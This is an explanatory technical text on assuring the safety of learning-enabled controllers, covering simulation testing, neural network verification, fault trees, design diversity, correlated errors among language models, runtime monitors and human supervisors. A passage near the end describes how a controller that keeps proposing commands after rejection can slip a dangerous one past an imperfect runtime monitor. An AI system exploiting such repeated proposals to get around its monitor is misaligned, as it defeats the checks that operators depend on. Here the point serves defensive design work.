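*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) objects that this approach, like releasing updates in phases, exposes other road users to undue risk. The objection is partly right. In the example, the chance of an eventual accident can still be as high as 10%, however slowly the fleet grows. Gradual growth does limit how many vehicles are in service when a serious fault appears. The calculation shows how much risk is being accepted, but it cannot make that risk acceptable to people who never agreed to it.

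### Why fewer take-overs do not establish safety

Developers sometimes cite a falling failure rate instead of a long clean record. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the times of failures that occurred while engineers were correcting faults, then extrapolates it to predict when the next failure will occur. Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from the software. They improved the forecasts by correcting for the models' past errors, and recommend using the forecasts to plan road tests but not to decide whether a car is safe.

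A take-over is an unreliable sign of danger. Drivers may intervene because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car, and they may overlook a dangerous situation that happens to end well. Better software can also make them less attentive. Suppose a car gets into 1,000 dangerous situations per million miles and its driver takes over in 990 of them. After an update, there are only 200, but the driver trusts the car more and takes over in 180. Take-overs have fallen by 82%, while the number of dangerous situations without a take-over has doubled from 10 to 20. A company that rewards fewer take-overs could also discourage drivers from intervening when they should.

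Even with a perfect count, the growth model can be slow to detect a bad update. If twenty releases have each been safer than the last and the twenty-first is much worse, the model will keep predicting improvement until the new version has failed often enough to change the curve. Zhao and colleagues would accept such a model as a source of prior confidence for conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), but only if engineers first removed the spurious take-overs, added the missed hazards and confirmed that the model's high-confidence predictions had been right as often as claimed.

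### Whether anyone can justify the prior confidence

The main objection to CBI is that its result depends so heavily on θ. If the engineers in the worked example set θ at 90% when their evidence supports only 50%, they will report 95% confidence after 830 clean demands but can justify only 68%. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can go wrong.

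Zhao and colleagues say θ should be based on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. The assessor should then lower the figure to allow for doubts about those data, and can raise it after failure-free simulation. However, the track records of similar systems are short. Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a supplier's earlier products, eight similar systems that all succeeded would justify 90% confidence in the next one, but 99% confidence would require 98 successful systems.

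Compliance with a standard is weaker support. Littlewood and colleagues have seen people claim 90% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ because the developers followed the SIL 4 requirements, but do not endorse that reasoning. Salako and Muhammad recommend questioning experts with formal methods, like those used in American nuclear risk assessments, and repeating the calculation if several values of θ remain defensible. In the worked example, assessors who cannot agree on whether θ is 80% or 90% could require 1,731 clean demands instead of 830.

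Neural networks make θ harder to justify. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose deriving it from evidence gathered while engineers prepare the data, design and train the network, and verify it. They restrict the method to networks that do not change during operation, and leave several steps as open problems. They see more promise in a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods, but acknowledge that how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars is still an open question.

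## Testing in simulation and proving properties of neural networks

Assessors find prior confidence hardest to justify for neural networks, but engineers can build some of it before installation. They can test the network in simulated situations and count its failures, or prove mathematically that it never gives a particular wrong output for any input in a stated range. A simulation can include the whole plant but covers only the cases that engineers run, while a proof usually covers only a single decision by the network.

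### From scenarios to a failure rate

To test a controller in simulation, engineers use the operational profile and reports of past incidents to list the situations it will encounter. They run the controller in a simulated plant that responds to its commands, and count the runs that end in failure. They then weight each result by how often that situation arises in service, because they simulate difficult situations far more often than those situations occur.

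Suppose the water company tests a new pump controller on 3,000 simulated tank fillings.

| Situation | Share of real fillings | Simulated runs | Failures | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor works | 98.9% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Radio link drops out | 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02% |
| Sensor drifts | 0.1% | 1,000 | 300 | 0.03% |
| All | 100% | 3,000 | 320 | 0.05% |

The controller failed in 10.7% of the runs, but the weighted estimate is one failure in 2,000 real fillings. The largest uncertainty is in the row with no failures, which covers runs with a working sensor. A thousand runs without a failure can rule out only a failure rate above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Almost all real fillings have a working sensor, so the true rate could be several times the estimate. The company would need about 30,000 such runs without a failure to lower that limit to 0.01%.

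A count of failures also leaves out near misses. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives each simulated drive a continuous safety score, such as the shortest time to a collision, and estimates how often the score would fall below a threshold in normal traffic. Engineers then don't have to decide whether each manoeuvre was correct, such as running a red light to avoid a crash. For the pump controller, the score could be the highest water level in each run. If the water often stops a centimetre below the rim, the engineers have a warning even if no run overflows.

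### The cost of rare failures

If the true failure probability is p, the relative error of an estimate from n independent runs is about 1/√(np). For a relative error r, engineers therefore need about 1/(pr²) runs. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes about 10⁸ runs, which would produce about 100 failures. At a minute each, the runs would take one computer 190 years, or a thousand computers about ten weeks. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives a figure consistent with this formula, 10⁷ runs for a relative error of 1% at a probability of one in 1,000.

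Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate how often rare failures occur. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service, then multiply each failure by a weight to correct for this. The weight is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of the simulated situation x in service and q(x) is its probability in the simulation.

Suppose a tank overflows only if the radio link drops out and the float switch sticks during the same filling. Each happens independently in one filling in 1,000, so the tank overflows once in a million fillings. If the engineers simulate each fault in half of the runs, a quarter of the runs end in an overflow. They weight each overflow by (0.001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶. In 300 runs they would expect 75 overflows, which gives an estimate of 75 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ / 300, or one in a million. The relative error is about 10%,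 the same as with 100 million ordinary runs.

The engineers can also reuse these runs for another site. In the mountain valley, where the link drops out in one filling in ten, they would replace 0.001 with 0.1 in the first part of the weight, and the estimate would rise to one in 10,000. They cannot convert a single reliability figure this way, because it does not record which conditions led to the failures.

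So few runs are enough only if the testers know which conditions are dangerous. Suppose a power surge can also weld the pump's contacts shut, so that neither the software nor the float switch can stop the pump, and that this happens once in 100,000 fillings. The true overflow rate is then eleven times the estimate, but 300 runs with surges at their real frequency have only a 0.3% chance of including this failure. The formula's estimates would still average out to the true rate over many repeated tests, but nearly every individual test would give an estimate that is much too low.

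Researchers therefore try to find the dangerous conditions automatically. According to *Flow to Rare Events* (2024), earlier methods gave unbiased estimates of risk for situations such as another car cutting in, but one of them assumed that the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles followed a bell curve. The paper proposes training a generative model called a normalizing flow to produce dangerous situations without that assumption. The model may represent known dangers more accurately, but engineers still have to ask whether the simulator contains dangers they don't know about.

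### Replaying past errors before each release

A regression suite is a set of tests that engineers repeat on every new version of a system. To guard against repeated errors, the suite needs a test for each corrected error that specifies the starting conditions, the sequence of events and the correct outcome. A controller's tests should run in a simulated plant, because a recorded log cannot show how the plant would respond to new commands.

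If the owners of the western solar plants had replayed the earlier grid faults on the new firmware with its actual settings, they could have found that the update had restored the old trip limits.

A test suite built only from past errors would probably have missed Waymo's school bus fault, which the company says was new in the August 2025 release. Engineers should therefore also test ordinary situations that the system has always handled well, especially those in which a failure could kill someone.

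Developers can also overfit a new version to the suite. If they retrain a network on the same 500 cases they test it on, a perfect score may show only that it learned those cases. Testing on variants withheld from training helps, but developers have to replace those variants once they have used the results to make changes. Even then, passing all 500 cases does not establish a failure rate, because the company chose the cases for their history instead of sampling them from the operational profile. The suite also omits errors that nobody noticed and mistakes by people outside the software, such as Waymo's remote assistant.

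### Whether the simulator is right

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with recordings from the real plant. They check how individual parts behave, such as how quickly a pump stops, and then whole events that they did not use to tune the simulator. These events should include faults, because a simulator can match hundreds of ordinary days and still leave out the function that matters in an emergency, as grid models did before the Odessa disturbances.

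A small error in a simulator can reverse a test result. Suppose the simulated pump takes 10 seconds to stop and the real one takes 15. A controller that sends the stop command 12 seconds before the tank is full will pass every simulated run and overflow the real tank every time. More runs would make the engineers more certain of the wrong answer. Importance sampling can make this worse, because it concentrates the runs in rare conditions, for which engineers have the fewest recordings to check the simulator against.

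*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports results only from simulation. The researchers trained a language model with 360 million parameters to change a nuclear reactor's power by moving its control rods, which absorb neutrons. They used a reactor simulator called KOMODO to generate up to 100,000 training examples, then tested the model in 2,000 new KOMODO runs.

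After training on all 100,000 examples, the model brought the power to within 5% of the target in 97.4% of runs and within 1% in 92.0%. With only 1,000 training examples, it came within 1% in just 6.0%. The larger training set also eliminated misses of more than 10% in the 2,000 runs. This shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of such misses is below about one in 670, and only for the situations the researchers sampled.

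The same simulator, KOMODO, was used to generate the training examples and evaluate the results. If KOMODO misrepresents how a particular reactor responds, the model would have learned the wrong command and the evaluation would have counted that command as correct. Every run also began with the control rods in the same positions. Lee and colleagues found that these starting positions influenced which control strategies the model tended to use, so the model might behave differently from another starting point.

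They also adapted the model to a second simulator, PyRK, and achieved more than 94% success. This is evidence that the training method works in both simulators. It does not show that a model trained in one would work unchanged in the other, let alone in a reactor, and the researchers do not claim that it would. They present the model as a possible component of a larger design with verification and monitoring, and acknowledge that they have not addressed abnormal operation or sensor faults.

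### Proving a property of a small network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated range. A program called a verifier searches for an input that violates the property. It reports a counterexample if it finds one, or a proof if it can show that none exists. It may also run out of time before doing either.

Consider a network that measures the disagreement between two level sensors. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 (tank empty) and 1 (tank full), and its output is

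y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method tracks the range of possible values through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs at most 1 and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both ReLUs equaling 1 at the same time, which cannot happen.

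The verifier can split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first ReLU is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the engineers have proved that y never exceeds 1. If they had asked for a limit of 0.9, the verifier could have given x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample.

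Splitting takes far more computation in larger networks. With 300 ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers compute tighter bounds before they split. If z = x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is at most (1 + z)/2, and ReLU(−z) is at most (1 − z)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels z and leaves 1, which proves the same limit without splitting. This works because the bounds preserve information about how each ReLU depends on the inputs.

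### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for some certified aircraft computers, and explored replacing it with 45 small networks that needed less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined a prototype of these networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no finite number of encounters can rule out faults between the tested points.

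The verifier Reluplex temporarily allowed a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent while it searched for a solution. It corrected the inconsistency when necessary, and split a ReLU into cases only after five corrections. After splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, it could often determine the state of all the others from their bounds.

The researchers tested ten properties. They proved that all 42 networks to which one property applied would never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Checking it took about four and a half days of computation, and they proved it for 41 networks but ran out of time on four. They also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulation had already revealed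 this discrepancy, and the researchers expected retraining to correct it.

Verification has since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check, often in a few seconds. The tools proved the property in 139 checks and found a counterexample in the other 47.

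The competition's main track has also grown. It had 16 sets of problems the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and now has 24 sets with 3,373 checks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled about 94% of those checks. The table gives its results for some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Checks | Proved | Violated | Not settled |
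|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power flow in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| All 24 sets | about 100 to 138 million | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

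The tool can settle a check either by proving that a network is robust or by finding a counterexample, so a settled check does not mean the network is safe. For traffic signs, the tool settled 80% of the checks by finding slightly altered images that the networks misclassified, and it proved none of the networks robust to the changes tested. Network size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. The tool settled every check on the largest network but left more than a third of those on the vision transformers unsettled, although each transformer had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers use operations that are more complicated than ReLUs and harder to bound tightly.

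These shares depend on which problems the designers chose, and several designers left out the easy ones. Still, the power-flow result is encouraging for infrastructure. Those networks predict how generators should meet the demand on a grid, and the checks test whether the predictions violate physical or equipment limits by more than a tolerance. Reactor-control models such as the one Lee and colleagues trained are much harder to verify. That model has 360 million parameters, which makes it more than twice the size of the largest network in the competition.

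Fast proofs can also improve a regression suite. The water company could require its network to stop the pump whenever the level reading has stayed unchanged for ten minutes while the pump is running. After each retraining, a verifier would check this property for every level from 0% to 100%, whereas replaying the recorded case tests only a reading frozen at 62%. A drifting sensor would still need a separate property.

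### What a proof leaves open

Engineers can prove the wrong property, or reject a good network because it fails a property it doesn't need. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Their verifier correctly found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but they later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

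A proof also covers only how the network responds to its inputs, which may be wrong. Suppose the water company proves that its network always stops the pump when the tank-level reading is above 95%. If the sensor freezes at 62%, the tank can overflow even though the proof is still valid.

For images, the range of inputs can be very narrow. One set of checks in the competition tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof does not cover a dirty lens or a dark room. Ladner and colleagues also repeat a warning from the designers of the power-flow checks that the tested changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

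Some proofs include the behaviour of the controlled machine, and these depend on a model just as a simulation does. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 checks in one set on the stability of a small drone's controller. The designers had represented the drone's motion with another small neural network, trained to approximate it. If that approximation is poor, a controller proved stable may still be unstable in flight.

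The proof must also cover the exact network in service. Designers of the competition's problems often simplified their networks so that verifiers could handle them, for example by replacing the core of an object detector with a much smaller one or giving transformers fewer layers. A proof about the simplified network does not apply to the original. Retraining also invalidates a proof because it changes the weights. Engineers therefore have to repeat the proof for each release and confirm that every unit runs the verified file.

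The same neural network file can behave slightly differently on another computer. Many verifiers treat its calculations as exact, but computers round numbers, and the size of the rounding error can depend on the software and the order of the calculations. Engineers can allow for this by proving a stricter limit than they need.

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, on a set of problems where the designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, compared with the winner's 123. Those results may be correct, but the designers had filtered out most of the cases with counterexamples, so a false proof would seldom be detected. ACT also gave ten incorrect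 answers on other problems. Engineers who rely on a proof should check it with a second, independently written verifier. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

### Combining robustness with the operational profile

A network is locally robust at an input if small changes to that input do not change its answer. Verifiers usually give a yes or no for each input they check, which helps little in estimating a failure rate. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that hardly any network will withstand every small change to every input, and that practical systems can accept some risk. They therefore estimate what proportion of nearby inputs the network gets wrong, and how often such inputs arise in service.

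The method divides the possible inputs into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. For each cell, engineers estimate the probability that an input in service will fall there and the share of the cell that the network misclassifies. They multiply these two numbers for each cell and add up the products. The total is the estimated probability that the network will misclassify a random input from the operational profile.

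Suppose 99% of the water company's readings fall in cells where the network misclassifies one input in a million, and 1% fall in cells, such as those for frozen sensors, where it misclassifies one in 1,000. The network would fail a yes-or-no reliability test in both groups. Its estimated error rate across all readings is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one error in 91,000 readings, and the rare cells account for about nine tenths of that risk. In the mountain valley, where 20% of readings fall in those cells, the same network would make an error about once in 5,000 readings.

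Dong and colleagues intend such estimates to serve as prior knowledge in a Bayesian assessment of the whole system. They demonstrated the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. It is easiest to apply to networks with few inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into ten intervals makes 100,000 cells, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a small colour image makes 10³⁰⁷². Engineers can examine only a tiny sample of those, and may miss the rare cells that contribute most of the risk. They would also struggle to estimate how often each image will occur in service.

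The probability of an error on a random input does not show whether errors will be scattered or consecutive. At one reading a minute, an error rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ gives about six errors per station a year. If they are scattered, the next reading will usually correct each one before the water has risen far. But a frozen sensor sends the same reading every minute, so a network that misclassifies that reading may repeat the error for an hour, which is long enough for the tank to overflow.

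## Analysing the whole design: backups, monitors and human supervisors

A neural network that misreads a frozen sensor for an hour will overflow a tank only if nothing else stops the pump. Engineers can therefore accept a controller whose reliability they cannot prove, as long as the rest of the design limits the harm its errors can cause.

Suppose the water company lets a learning controller run the pump at each station. The company keeps the float switch as a separate trip system, which is equipment used only to shut something down before it becomes dangerous. The switch contains no software and does not use the level sensor, but it stops the pump by opening the same electrical contacts that the controller uses.

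### Finding out what can go wrong

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every part of a plant, the ways it can fail and what each failure would do.

| Part | Failure | Effect | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Reading freezes at 62% | Controller keeps the pump running | Float switch |
| Learning controller | Commands "run" when the tank is full | Water keeps rising | Float switch |
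| Learning controller | Commands "stop" during the morning demand | Tank empties | Nothing |
| Float switch | Sticks in the low position | None until the controller makes an error | Regular tests |
| Pump contacts | Weld shut | Neither device can stop the pump | Nothing |

The list quickly shows that a single part, the contacts, can disable both devices, so the company can give the float switch its own set. FMEA is less useful for accidents that require two failures, because engineers usually consider one failure at a time. It also works poorly for a learning controller, because engineers can list the controller's wrong commands but not all the inputs that would lead to them.

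A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its causes. Engineers join causes with an AND gate if all of them have to happen, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. Once the switch has its own contacts, the tank overflows if the controller leaves the pump running and the switch fails to stop it. If the controller makes 0.1 dangerous errors a year and the switch has a pfd of 0.01, the AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 overflows a year, or one every 1,000 years at each station.

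Splitting the claim this way makes the evidence much easier to collect. To show directly that a station overflows no more than once in 1,000 years, the company would need about 3,000 station-years without an overflow, which would take its forty stations 75 years. To support a rate of 0.1 controller errors a year, it needs about 30 station-years without a dangerous error, which the stations complete in nine months. The float switch must respond correctly to 299 demands without a failure, which technicians can create by lifting the float. The nine months count as evidence only if the company includes every controller error that the switch stopped.

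A stuck float goes unnoticed until someone tests it or the tank overfills. If it sticks once in 50 years on average and a technician tests it once a year, it will on average have been stuck for six months when the test reveals it. Its pfd is then about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Testing every three months would lower that to 0.0025. If the installer had mounted the float above the rim of the tank, the switch would pass every test by hand but never prevent an overflow.

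System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines commands rather than broken parts. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the plant. For each command, they ask whether danger could arise if the controller omits it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, stops it too soon, or continues it too long. Finally, they look for what could cause each dangerous case.

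At the pumping station, if the controller does not send "stop" when the tank is full, the tank overflows. If it sends "stop" before the morning demand, the town is left without water. This shortage can happen without any part breaking, as it did when the company's earlier correction rejected a correct reading. The float switch cannot prevent the shortage because it can only stop the pump, and a fault tree for overflows would not include the problem. STPA also covers the people who control the plant. Engineers who ask what happens when a technician omits an update will find the spare controller in the storeroom that brought the old error back.

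### When the controller and the trip fail together

The calculation of one overflow in 1,000 years assumes that the float switch is no more likely to fail when the controller has just made an error than at any other time. This assumption can be wrong even if the two devices share no parts. Suppose the float sticks on 10% of demands in freezing weather, which makes up 5% of the year, and on 0.5% of demands otherwise. Its average pfd is about 0.01. But if ice also disturbs the level sensor, so that half of the controller's errors happen in freezing weather, the switch will fail on about 5% of demands and overflows will be about five times as frequent as calculated.

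Adding a second float switch can disappoint for a similar reason. If each has a pfd of 0.01 and they fail independently, both fail on one demand in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Engineers allow for shared failures with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a channel's failures that also disable the other channel. For two channels that each have a pfd of p, the chance that both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β at 10%, shared failures contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ and independent failures contribute 0.009² = 8.1 × 10⁻⁵. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻³, roughly eleven times the figure for fully independent switches. In this simple model, adding a third identical switch would only reduce the total to about 10⁻³. The company would do better to lower β by replacing one switch with a pressure sensor and having different technicians maintain the two devices. If β fell to 2%, the total would drop to about 3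 × 10⁻⁴.

Even an independent trip may not be enough protection against a repeated error. If an update causes a station's controller to leave the pump running once a week, the float switch has to stop the pump 52 times a year, and the tank overflows about once every two years.

### Programs written by separate teams

A second copy of the same software is a poor backup because it contains the same faults. *GURU* (2026) describes such faults as the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants' digital controls, and design diversity as the established defence. In design diversity, separate teams build different solutions to the same problem.

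The 27-version experiment that Butler and Finelli cited tested how well this defence works. Knight and Leveson ran the experiment and described it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote the programs, which decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then compared its results on the million inputs with those of a trusted reference program.

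Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, when about 127 would be expected if their failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Diversity still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million and an average pair failed together on about 13, so a pair was about 54 times less likely to fail together than one program was to fail alone. This corresponds to a beta factor of about 2%. If failures had been independent, an average pair would have failed together on only about 0.36 inputs in a million, so a designer who multiplied the two failure rates would have underestimated the risk of joint failure by a factor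 of about 36.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, and so did the most experienced real-time programmer in the group. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the rates may differ in industry.

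### Correlated errors between AI models

AI has made it easier to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those had no failures on a million inputs. But 429 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometry mistake, regardless of the agent or language.

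The researchers also formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 in a million for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs gave about 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. No combination beat the best single model. The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is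 a safety problem because a plant is most likely to need its backup in unusual conditions.

Models that answer questions have the same problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The forecasting errors of three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

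It is unclear whether better models reduce the overlap. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models wrote code with more distinctive failures. The first study counted identical wrong answers, while the second counted failures on the same test.

For the pumping station, a second neural network would be a weak backup for the first, especially if both read the same sensor. A float switch would be better because it detects the water by a different principle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same argument for learning systems in general, favouring different algorithms or kinds of sensor over replicas.

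### Runtime monitors

While a trip can only shut the pump down, a runtime monitor can check the learning controller's commands and hand control to a simpler, verified controller when those commands become dangerous. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. At the pumping station, the fallback could be a fixed rule that starts the pump at 40% and stops it at 85%. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the learning controller's authority without having to verify the controller itself.

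Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the monitor again. This removes much of the difficulty with corrected versions, whose operating record would otherwise start again from zero. They caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

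The US Air Force uses a monitor of this kind, Auto GCAS, to prevent fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 hard over Arizona. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned the student and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the student could not respond, so a ground-proximity warning alone, like the one in airliners, would not have been enough. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success.

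A monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer brake in time. Suppose the water in a pumping station's tank rises 2 mm a second. The monitor checks the level every 5 seconds, the pump takes 15 seconds to stop, and the sensor can read 20 mm too low. The monitor must then switch when the water is at least 2 × (5 + 15) + 20 = 60 mm below the rim. If the engineers think the pump stops in 10 seconds, they will allow only 50 mm, and the tank can overflow even though the monitor works as designed.

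A wider margin guards against such mistakes but causes more false alarms. A monitor that checks every 5 seconds makes about 6.3 million checks a year. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the fallback, each station has about six false alarms a year, compared with one dangerous controller error in ten years. Staff who see more than sixty false alarms for every real one will be tempted to disconnect the monitor. Because of this risk, the designers of Auto GCAS gave preventing nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*.

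*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that limits engineers calculate in advance take little computing power to check but tend to trigger the fallback too early. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by having the monitor calculate at each check whether the fallback could still recover the system, but this needs more computing power during operation.

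The fallback must also not disturb the wider system, as the data centres' mass switch to backup power did.

A controller that retries after each rejection can get a dangerous command past a monitor that looks reliable. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a monitor that wrongly approves 5% of dangerous commands. If a controller proposes ten different dangerous commands and the monitor's mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After fifty proposals, the chance is 92%. This can happen without a malicious controller, because planning software often proposes another action when a monitor rejects the first.

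The suggested remedy is for the monitor to work out the whole set of commands it classes as safe before the controller proposes any. Engineers then limit the chance that this set contains even one dangerous command. The controller can choose from the set any number of times without raising the risk at that step, provided it cannot bypass the monitor.

A monitor that depends on the same frozen sensor as the controller cannot distinguish a full tank from one that is 62% full, and no calculation can fix this. If it allows pumping, the full tank may overflow, and if it forbids pumping, the town may run short of water. Wan and colleagues prove that when two states are indistinguishable but require different decisions, the chance of a dangerous approval and the chance of a needless refusal add up to at least 1. Their paper is a draft, but it is hard to dispute that a monitor needs its own source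 of information about the plant.

### The human supervisor

Many designs rely on a person as the last layer of protection. If an operator caught nine in ten of the errors that got past the float switch, the fault tree would give one overflow per station in 10,000 years. Human error probabilities for routine tasks are a poor basis for assuming that catch rate, because watching a machine that almost never fails is not a routine task. The operator's screen also shows the same false reading of 62%.

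In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators have to watch for rare faults, but even a motivated person cannot concentrate on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. When a fault occurs, they have to take over with skills that have faded from lack of practice. If the computer decides faster than a person can, they also cannot check its decisions in time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

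Later research supports much of this. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites evidence that people cannot sustain efficient attention for hours, and that operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error when their system fails once in 10 million hours.

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, when a person follows the system's wrong advice. They cite an American investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

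Experiments have measured how often people miss the failures of automated systems they supervise. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while an automatic system watched for engine faults. The volunteers noticed about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability varied. The difference disappeared when watching for faults was their only task. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students with an automated aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges.

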